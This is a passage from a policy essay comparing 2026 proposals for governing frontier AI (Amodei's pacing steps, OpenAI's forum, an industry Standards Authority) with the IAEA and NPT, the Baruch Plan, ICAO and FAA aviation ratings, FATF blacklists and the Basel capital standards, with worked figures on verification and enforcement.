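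In the third, global step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and would take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The third includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile forces.

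An ascending series of agreements lets the rivals begin where their interests already coincide. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and a ban would not weaken either country's position in AI. The column's complaint is about the higher levels. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI system trains its successor looks the same from outside as one where it answers users' questions. SALT therefore shows that rivals can agree on a limit, but it offers little help in measuring whether they are keeping to a limit on this kind of training.

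Amodei also attached conditions to pacing, which was to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

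Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average. If American companies delayed reaching a dangerous level of capability by a year and Chinese companies kept to their old schedule, the Chinese companies would reach it about five months before the Americans. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires China either to slow down as well or to fall further behind. His third step is meant to slow China down, and his restrictions are meant to increase its lag. Chinese developers who distill American models would slow down somewhat when the Americans did.

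The restrictions may make the agreement harder to get. The column in The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch up. The column reports that this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. It criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

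That criticism is only partly fair. Amodei's plan doesn't require chip controls to persuade China to slow down, as long as they keep the United States far enough ahead to slow down safely on its own. But the United States would then be pausing without an agreement. Beijing could reasonably doubt an offer of joint restraint from a country that is trying to widen its lead at the same time.

In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is not easy to reconcile with a series of agreements whose highest level is a full pause. Perhaps he rejects only a pause that China does not join.

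Most of the November essay's proposals concern national law. Amodei wanted legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads these five measures as a minimum and notes that Amodei, unlike Lehane, opposed a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Anthropic had meanwhile begun the first step by working with embedded evaluators.

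### The companies' own Standards Authority

Amodei wrote that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation was on its way, as quoted in The Indian Express. On 15 September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. By 28 September it was named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site. The organisation was still only planned at that point.

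Stan contrasts the plan with the companies' earlier wish for federal oversight, since this authority would be their own. That makes the comparison with FINRA doubtful. An authority modeled on FINRA would write rules for its members and discipline those who break them. But the SEC oversees FINRA, and the law keeps brokers from leaving it. Three companies cannot create a government overseer or such a law by agreement, and without them, a company that disliked a ruling could resign and release its model anyway. The antitrust problem in Amodei's second step would also remain, at least for any rule on how fast members may advance.

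In 2023 the same three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* lists the body's objectives as safety research, standardised evaluations and best practices. The new authority would duplicate much of this unless it could make members do things they would rather not do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company may sincerely want a slower race, but it would also profit from rules that preserve its lead. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with part of this problem by letting outsiders see whether a company follows the rules, but they would not help if the rules were too weak.

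### Executives who prefer openness to coordination

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have argued against leaving advanced AI to a few careful companies, though their best-known statements predate the plans of 2026. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that publishing models would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also thought that keeping models closed would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies, because Chinese spies could steal the models anyway. A year later he qualified this, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

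At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Huang thought that safe development had to happen in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep from China.

Huang's remark is an argument against secrecy, which outside evaluators would partly address. Zuckerberg's point is harder for the new plans to address. Hassabis offers open-source developers seats on the board, but a compulsory test would burden them more than other developers, because they cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, even if the test missed something.

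The table sets these plans beside OpenAI's.

| Proposal | Model body | National or international | Who pays | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | IAEA, aviation rules, financial standards | International, US-led | Not specified | Nobody, under the September plan |
| Hassabis's standards body | FINRA | National at first, as a start for international standards | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would keep a model off the US market |
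| Amodei's testing law | FAA | National | Not specified | The US government, from the start |
| Amodei's third step | SALT, for the speed limit | International, including China | Not specified | Presumably each government, for its own companies |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | FINRA | Private body of three US companies | Presumably its members | Nobody by law, unless Congress acts |

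## What would copying the nuclear agency involve?

Altman has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI since 2023. His 2023 plan borrowed the agency's inspections, while the forum he proposed in July 2026 borrows mainly its offer of technology to countries that follow the rules. In the nuclear case, inspections and access to technology are linked, and both depend on a material that inspectors can weigh and a treaty that requires most states to accept inspection but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers.

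### How the agency checks a state

A state under full inspection first declares its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium. It reports how much it has, in what form and where. Plant operators record everything that comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare these records with what they find on site. The IAEA calls the whole system of checks "safeguards", and at its core is a piece of bookkeeping:

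unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should then hold 110. If inspectors measure only 102, the state has to explain what happened to the other 8 kilograms.

The IAEA would take that shortfall very seriously, because 8 kilograms of plutonium is one "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount of a material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture.

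| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so about 10 tonnes of natural uranium contain 75 kilograms of it. The threshold is higher for low-enriched material because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich it.

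Experts dispute these numbers, but they can at least state their disagreement in kilograms. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes a common reading of the 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. Analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut to about an eighth, or about 1 and 3 kilograms. By that standard, the missing plutonium in the example would be enough for eight bombs.

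Bookkeeping alone is not enough, because no plant measures its stock perfectly. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium, a measurement error of one per cent is a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and devices that reveal tampering, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also describes machines that count and measure material automatically between visits. If the figures do not match, the agency first asks the state for an explanation. It may then recount the material, sometimes with part of the plant shut down, or request a special inspection that goes beyond its normal access.

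If that fails, the procedure in the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, applies. The inspectors report the breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also withdraw its help, ask for its materials back and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can go further and impose sanctions or authorise force, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out.

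North Korea shows how much depends on that last step. Inspectors found in the 1990s that its declarations were inconsistent, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts among the system's successes. The inspectors did succeed at detection, but North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Technology in return for inspection

The agency was set up to promote nuclear energy as well as to carry out inspections. Under Article II of its Statute, it is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. The founders imagined it as something like a bank for nuclear material. Members with spare uranium would make some available, and others would apply for it, along with equipment and advice, for civilian projects.

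Inspection was originally a condition of such help, so a state that asked for none could keep inspectors out. Under Article XII, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards cover, and to anyone whose job involves the material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a separate agreement, made inspection a general duty for most of its members. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the IAEA supplied it. In return, the five commit to pursuing disarmament, and the treaty promises everyone access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Klein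 and Patrick (2024), who examined this bargain as a model of conditional access for AI.

Nearly all the states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise, but the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes still have their arsenals almost sixty years later. A country considering a similar bargain over AI would have reason to ask for the benefits early.

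### The position of the leading states

The NPT does not require the five weapon states to accept inspection. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities, on terms it negotiated itself. In a protocol published by the UK government (2018), Britain commits to describing activities linked to nuclear work in non-weapon states, and to supplying operational information identified by the IAEA "and agreed to by the United Kingdom". Such reports help inspectors follow material in other countries, but they do not limit the British arsenal. According to the encyclopedia article *Weapon-Grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking*, the weapon states keep their methods of tracking their own material partly or wholly secret.

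The technically advanced states also have reserved seats on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. Currently, 13 of the Board's 35 members hold seats this way. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22.

This privilege is moderate because each governor has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions, so the advanced states cannot block a finding against one of them without other governors' support. The five weapon states have a veto at the next stage because they are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and any of them can stop sanctions against itself or a friend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the result "structural domination" because states without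 nuclear weapons have little control over how the regime enforces its rules.

For AI, the exemption matters more than the seats. The NPT is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five states that already have them, so inspecting the others makes sense. But much of the AI danger that Altman and Amodei describe comes from what the leading developers will build next. A faithful copy of the nuclear regime would exempt the United States and China, where those developers are, and send inspectors to countries that train no frontier models.

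Altman is right that the IAEA began its work while the superpowers were arming, but the agency did not slow them down. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, two years after the agency opened. The superpowers limited their arsenals later, through agreements they negotiated with each other, as in the SALT talks that Amodei cites.

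Some of the Statute's other rules would be easier to copy. IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government, members promise not to try to influence them, and the staff must protect industrial secrets. An AI forum that relied on CAISI for testing would have no comparable protection against pressure from the White House.

### The stronger agency that the Soviet Union refused

The United States had first considered a far more powerful body. In March 1946, consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They assumed that inspections could not prevent an arms race. They therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself, while states ran only civilian plants under licence. The authority would spread its facilities among countries so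 that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the facilities on their soil.

A technical weakness of the report was its proposal to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that the fuel would run a reactor but not a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never worked out. Plans for AI that rely on untested monitoring methods could fail in the same way.

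Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, presented a revised version in June. He left mining and refining to private industry, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Above all, the Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources first, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the process without losing much.

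Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's two bargaining chips were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, national law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, could not accept that. In December the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

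The Soviets had several reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have found targets for a preventive attack, and Stalin did not want foreigners looking around the country in any case. The West also dominated the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would be "in reality, probably… American".

According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. OpenAI's plan for American leadership is open to this objection. If a forum asked Chinese developers to open their models to CAISI's testers before American developers had to accept any limit, Beijing would be in much the same position as Moscow in 1946.

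Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Stalin had been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American side was negotiating only for propaganda. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

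The idea of an international agency returned in December 1953 with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to share civilian technology. This time the Soviet Union took part. The agency's Statute could take effect only after at least three of five named powers (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) had ratified it. The agency, established in 1957, owned no mines and placed no demands on the superpowers' arsenals. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes it as "much weaker" than the earlier design, which was probably why both superpowers could join.

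### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Even after the NPT widened their task, inspectors mostly checked what states declared. Iraq joined the treaty and let them examine its declared material, but these checks gave little warning that it was also running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors with a mandate from the Security Council discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, much of it at sites Iraq had never reported.

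The agency's members closed the gap with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. The *Glossary* of Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) defines it as an agreement that complements a state's safeguards agreement and strengthens the safeguards system. A state that adopts it reports much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for tiny particles that can reveal undeclared enrichment. According to Baker, the protocol changes fairly little at declared sites.

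States can decline to sign it. States also help inspectors in other ways, and so do outsiders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's undeclared facilities in the early 2000s, but an Iranian opposition group had publicly named the enrichment site at Natanz before inspectors went there. The agency then established what Iran had been doing. A forum for AI would need a way to receive and follow up on reports from intelligence services and company employees.

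Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, disputes some critics' conclusion that the IAEA has failed as a model. He says most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. The case of Iraq partly supports him because members strengthened the system, although they discovered its fault only after a war.

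### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance and found the IAEA among the most frequently discussed and most criticised models. Defenders of the comparison mostly treat computing hardware as AI's counterpart to uranium. Belfield notes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He also expects the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide.

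He proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread the technology and oversee it, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would restore the link between access and inspection that Altman's forum lacks. The agreement would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, than on countries that have to buy them.

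Chips are also harder to find than uranium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues support controls on computing power but caution that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lower one, which suggests that chips are poorly tracked at present. An estimate that imprecise would be of little use to an IAEA inspector accounting for a country's plutonium.

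The "significant quantity" causes a deeper difficulty. Belfield would give special scrutiny to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that. For a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the threshold therefore corresponds to

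10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If 29,000 H100s were the significant quantity for AI, a developer could do the same work with half as many chips by running them for 200 days instead of 100. OpenAI could have done it in less than two days with all the computing power it was using at the end of 2025. Better training methods also produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the danger that the figure represents changes over time, while the plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. Belfield admits that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

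### Where the comparison breaks down

When someone diverts plutonium, the plant has less of it, and its records can reveal the loss. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An agency also can't call for the return of published weights, as the IAEA's Board can with uranium. Belfield answers the general complaint that AI is intangible by pointing out that inspectors can monitor a training run while it is under way. That is a good answer for new models, but it doesn't help with copies of existing ones.

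Inspectors would also have to judge what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the IAEA's authority rests on counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and that there is no equivalent measure for AI capabilities. According to Hatz, Baker argues more optimistically that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying a nuclear one if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time.

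Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned and funded the early nuclear programmes. This difference is less of an obstacle than it seems. Companies own many of today's nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them because the state has agreed to inspections and requires the owners to cooperate. A government could agree to inspections of its AI developers and require their cooperation too, but it would first need officials who understand the technology about as well as the companies do.

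Commercial use is a more serious problem. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to around 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer more than 90 per cent, so a state can have nuclear electricity without coming very close to a bomb. The NPT's bargain depends on that gap. An AI model that repairs a company's software may also be able to break into someone else's, and limiting the dangerous ability may weaken the useful one. Governments would also be restricting a technology that much of their economy already relies on, which was not true of nuclear energy in the 1940s.

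Critics add that the world agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but has no such agreement about AI. Belfield thinks the major governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply the missing evidence. The break-in to Hugging Face's computer systems has since provided some of that evidence, but it killed nobody, so it's unlikely to persuade governments as Hiroshima did.

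The nuclear regime also took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded twelve years after the first bomb, and the NPT came into force thirteen years after that, in 1970. Amodei's warning in September concerned the following six to twelve months. Belfield would build his agency step by step from the existing network of safety institutes, and he notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This is a sensible way to begin, but the most it could soon produce is an equivalent of the IAEA as it was in 1957.

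*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It then considers an international monopoly on advanced AI, which is close to what Oppenheimer's group recommended in 1946. This would deal with some inspection problems, but the leading states would have to give up their own projects.

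One reason they might refuse, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, is that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can certainly retaliate after an attack, while nobody can yet see a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Hatz summarises Boudreaux and colleagues as saying that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China's models may be close enough to American ones for the two countries to develop a comparable shared interest. But China is still so far behind in computing power that it could see an early freeze much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

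## What would copying aviation and financial bodies involve?

Altman's other two models are aviation safety rules and international financial standards. When a country falls short of these, the penalty comes mostly from other countries' regulators, banks and investors, who restrict what its companies can do abroad. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neither system divides countries into those that must accept inspection and those that may refuse it, and neither relies on the Security Council for enforcement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI organisation on this pattern. How far it would restrain the leading states depends on who controls the markets that the penalties restrict access to.

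### How an aviation standard takes effect

The Convention on International Civil Aviation established ICAO. Fifty-two governments signed it in Chicago in December 1944, at a conference called by the United States. The Soviet Union did not attend and joined ICAO only in 1970. ICAO now has 193 member states and manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, most of them in 19 annexes to the convention.

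A panel of experts usually drafts a new standard, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission asks governments to comment on it. ICAO's 36-member Council adopts the standard if two-thirds of its members support it. Member states then have three months to register disapproval, according to ICAO's chart of the process, and the standard fails if a majority do. Otherwise it becomes effective about four months after adoption and applies four months after that.

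Even then, a state may keep a different rule, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to report the difference to ICAO. This duty covers standards but not recommended practices, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains. Other governments therefore know where a country departs from the common rule. OpenAI's September plan also leaves adoption to governments, and a similar duty would improve it while adding little burden.

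ICAO's procedure is slow for AI. It typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, though urgent matters can move faster. At the recent pace, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise by about 28 points in that time, more than three times the average gap between American and Chinese models.

Every member of the International Civil Aviation Organization has a vote in its Assembly, which meets every three years and elects the Council. The organization's founding convention requires the Assembly to give adequate representation on the Council to the states most important in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to all major regions. A large aviation power is therefore almost assured of a seat, but it has one vote and no veto.

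Countries that had no part in the Chicago negotiations had a practical reason to join because their airlines wanted to fly abroad. Members must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Trager and colleagues note that China's aviation law contains the same condition. Countries can turn away an airline from a country with laxer rules.

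ICAO also audits how well its member governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control, and it publishes the results. Its auditors can declare a "significant safety concern" if the supervision seems seriously deficient. ICAO cannot ground a country's aircraft, however, and much of its follow-up consists of organising help. After its 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

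### The American market as the penalty

A country with poor supervision has more to fear from the US regulator, the FAA. Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022) says the FAA began rating other countries in 1992. The agency rates those whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or share flight codes with American airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency judges the country's ability to apply ICAO's standards, not the individual airline's. It looks at eight elements of supervision, including legislation, trained staff, licensing and the resolution of safety problems.

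Airlines from a Category 1 country can serve the United States and share codes with American carriers without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). If the FAA puts a country in Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing American routes but cannot open new ones, so an airline that does not yet fly to the United States cannot start.

In October 2018, the FAA reassessed Costa Rica, which had held the higher of its ratings, Category 1, since 1996, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA discussed the results with Costa Rican officials in February 2019 and downgraded the country that May. It restored the Category 1 rating after reassessments in 2020 and another meeting in January 2021, according to Air Freight News. OpenAI's claim that aviation standards leave national authority intact is legally true, but Costa Rica had to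 satisfy a foreign agency before its airlines could expand in their largest nearby market.

The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites as evidence of the programme's effectiveness that 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The figure is encouraging but limited, because the FAA does not rate countries whose airlines have no business with the United States, and it has no leverage over those countries.

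ICAO therefore sets the standard, but much of the penalty for failing to meet it comes from the size of the American market. The European Union and China have related policies, so an airline that wants to serve the biggest markets must satisfy several regulators. A small country has no comparable leverage. Costa Rica could in principle refuse American airlines if it thought the FAA was doing a poor job, but it would lose much of its tourist trade.

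Large markets can restrain the United States, though. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months had killed 346 people, China grounded the model on the 11th and the European Union on the 12th. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, followed on the 13th. ICAO had no power to ground the aircraft, but foreign regulators could act against the leading state's judgement because it flew in their airspace and their own airlines had bought it.

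### Lists of countries that fail to stop money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty, but it can put pressure on countries that never joined it. The G7 set it up in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing. It began with 16 members, mostly rich countries, and now has about forty. They decide by consensus, so there is no formal vote in which a small member could defeat a large one.

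FATF's members evaluate each other. Evaluators from other member governments and international organisations check whether a country has adopted the rules and whether its authorities apply them effectively, using 11 defined outcomes. FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the country has agreed to fix them, or on its "blacklist" if it is not cooperating. It asks other countries to take countermeasures against those on the blacklist. In February 2021, the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had only Iran and North Korea.

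States outside FATF's founding group came to follow its rules partly because regional bodies carry out similar evaluations, and partly because they feared being named as uncooperative. FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in June 2000, naming 15, including Russia. Russia tightened its laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003.

Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks may drop customers in a listed country because the extra checks cost too much, and investors may treat the list as a sign of risk. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing, and left out China because of its size and other unusual features.

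The difficulty is that investors may leave a listed country for other reasons, such as a poor credit rating or a global recession. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible variables with which to account for such reasons, far too many for an ordinary regression. They therefore used a method called lasso, which adds a penalty for every coefficient and so reduces most of them to zero. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. Then they put all the selected variables into an ordinary regression:

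inflowᵢₜ = α × listedᵢₜ + selected controls + country effect + error.

Here *i* is the country and *t* is the quarter. "Listed" equals 1 in the seven quarters from three before FATF's announcement to three after it, and α is the estimated effect. Gaps in the data reduced the sample for this step to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed.

| Type of inflow | Estimated change, % of quarterly GDP | 95% interval |
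|---|---|---|
| All capital | −7.6 | −10.5 to −4.6 |
| Direct investment | −3.0 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| Shares and bonds | −2.9 | −4.9 to −1.0 |
| Other, including bank loans | −3.6 | −4.9 to −2.2 |

The components do not add up to the total because each row comes from a separate regression. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the estimate for all capital amounts to about $1.9 billion less foreign money per quarter.

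The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Grey-listing accounts for only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, and the estimate falls to 4.8 per cent if the window covers just one quarter on either side of the announcement. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Neither study can fully rule out an unmeasured cause, such as a corruption scandal that leads to a listing and also frightens investors.

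An AI forum would need very little legal power to publish a list of badly supervised countries, like FATF's list. But banks take FATF's list seriously because their own regulators can fine them for handling criminal money. A company that buys AI services from a badly supervised country currently runs no comparable risk. Governments would have to create one, for instance by making the buyer liable for harm, before the list had much effect.

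FATF has also been gentler with the United States, its most powerful member, than its lists might suggest. In 2016 its evaluators found that the United States was doing too little to identify the real owners of American companies and rated it non-compliant on that rule and three others, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

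### The Basel Committee and a leader that delays

The Basel Committee, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets standards for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries established it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States had exposed weak supervision of international banking. The BIS confirmed the new committee in a press release of 12 February 1975. Brookings, in its call for enforceable AI standards, makes the common mistake of writing that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, a stricter set of rules, followed that crisis.

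The date matters for anyone who wants to copy the committee. It was not a quick response by heads of government to a catastrophe. Officials who supervised banks had been meeting for more than thirteen years before they agreed on their first capital standard, in July 1988, and it gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply. That standard, Basel I, required

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Suppose a bank had lent $100 million to companies, weighted at 100 per cent, and $100 million in home mortgages, weighted at 50 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets were $150 million, so it needed 8 per cent of that, or $12 million, in capital.

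Concern about access to large markets had helped bring about the agreement. The United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard in January 1987, which gave other countries' banks reason to worry about their access to New York and London. The weights in Basel I also favoured the countries that wrote it, without naming them. Lending to the government of a member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had a weight of zero, whereas foreign-currency loans to most other governments had a weight of 100 per cent.

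The Basel Committee decides by consensus, and its members promise to apply its standards to their internationally active banks. The standards have no legal force of their own, but almost all countries with such banks adopted Basel I, including many without a seat on the committee. A bank that wanted to do business abroad needed foreign supervisors and lenders to consider it sound. Membership widened only later, and China joined in 2009. The committee now has 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions.

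From 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to calculate some of their risks, subject to conditions, and Basel II extended this in 2004. After the financial crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported, and the committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The final part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, therefore limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. An AI developer that tests its own models has a similar incentive to choose methods that give favourable results, and a forum could set minimum requirements that apply whatever those tests show.

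The United States has been slow to adopt that final part. The committee wanted it to start in January 2022 but postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. American regulators did not publish a proposal until July 2023, and their proposed start date was July 2025. Banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, outlined a softer version that would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 9 per cent instead of 19. Regulators had still not issued a final rule by the end of July 2025.

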